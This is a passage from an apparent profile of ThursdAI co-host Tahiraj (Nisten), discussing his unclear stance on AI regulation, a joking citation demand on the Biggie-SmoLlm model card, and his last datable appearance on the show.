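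The remark works as a joke about European regulators but is weak as an argument, because the two kinds of restriction differ. European lawmakers set conditions for products sold in Europe, whereas the American order shut people out because of their nationality. Those people had no say in the order, and most had no part in writing Europe's rules. Gostev argued in the same discussion that the order was commercially bad for the United States but disastrous for Europe, which has basically one frontier lab and many start-ups that depend on foreign models. Ravenwolf saw the order as a warning that countries need their own AI.

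None of this tells us whether Tahiraj opposed the American order, European regulation or both.

The views of people around Tahiraj don't establish Tahiraj's own. Karan Malhotra of Nous Research said on ThursdAI in July 2023 that his group wanted to "take the power back from people like OpenAI and anthropic" and make models that were easy for everyone to run. Tahiraj's releases fit that aim, but someone can publish small models for home computers and still want limits on the most powerful ones. Joining a group called open/acc doesn't show whether Tahiraj wants such limits either.

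Tahiraj has been much clearer about credit. Near the top of the Biggie-SmoLlm card, Tahiraj tells researchers in capital letters to cite the page and Hartford's group's optimiser in future papers, or have their organisation "dragged" on Twitter. Tahiraj adds that they had already done this to Cohere, a Toronto AI company, but were on good terms with it again and had since visited. The tone is joking, but the complaint is serious in open development, where a company can use work from a model card without crediting the person who did it. One reply is that papers should cite what they relied on, and a card with no benchmark results gives researchers little to cite beyond the model and the code.

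### The latest confirmed appearance

The remark about Europe is also the latest datable evidence of Tahiraj on the show. Pod Engine's ThursdAI page, which lists episodes up to 16 October 2026, still includes Nisten among the hosts, but its host list covers the show as a whole and doesn't establish who took part that week. No announcement of Tahiraj's departure turned up.
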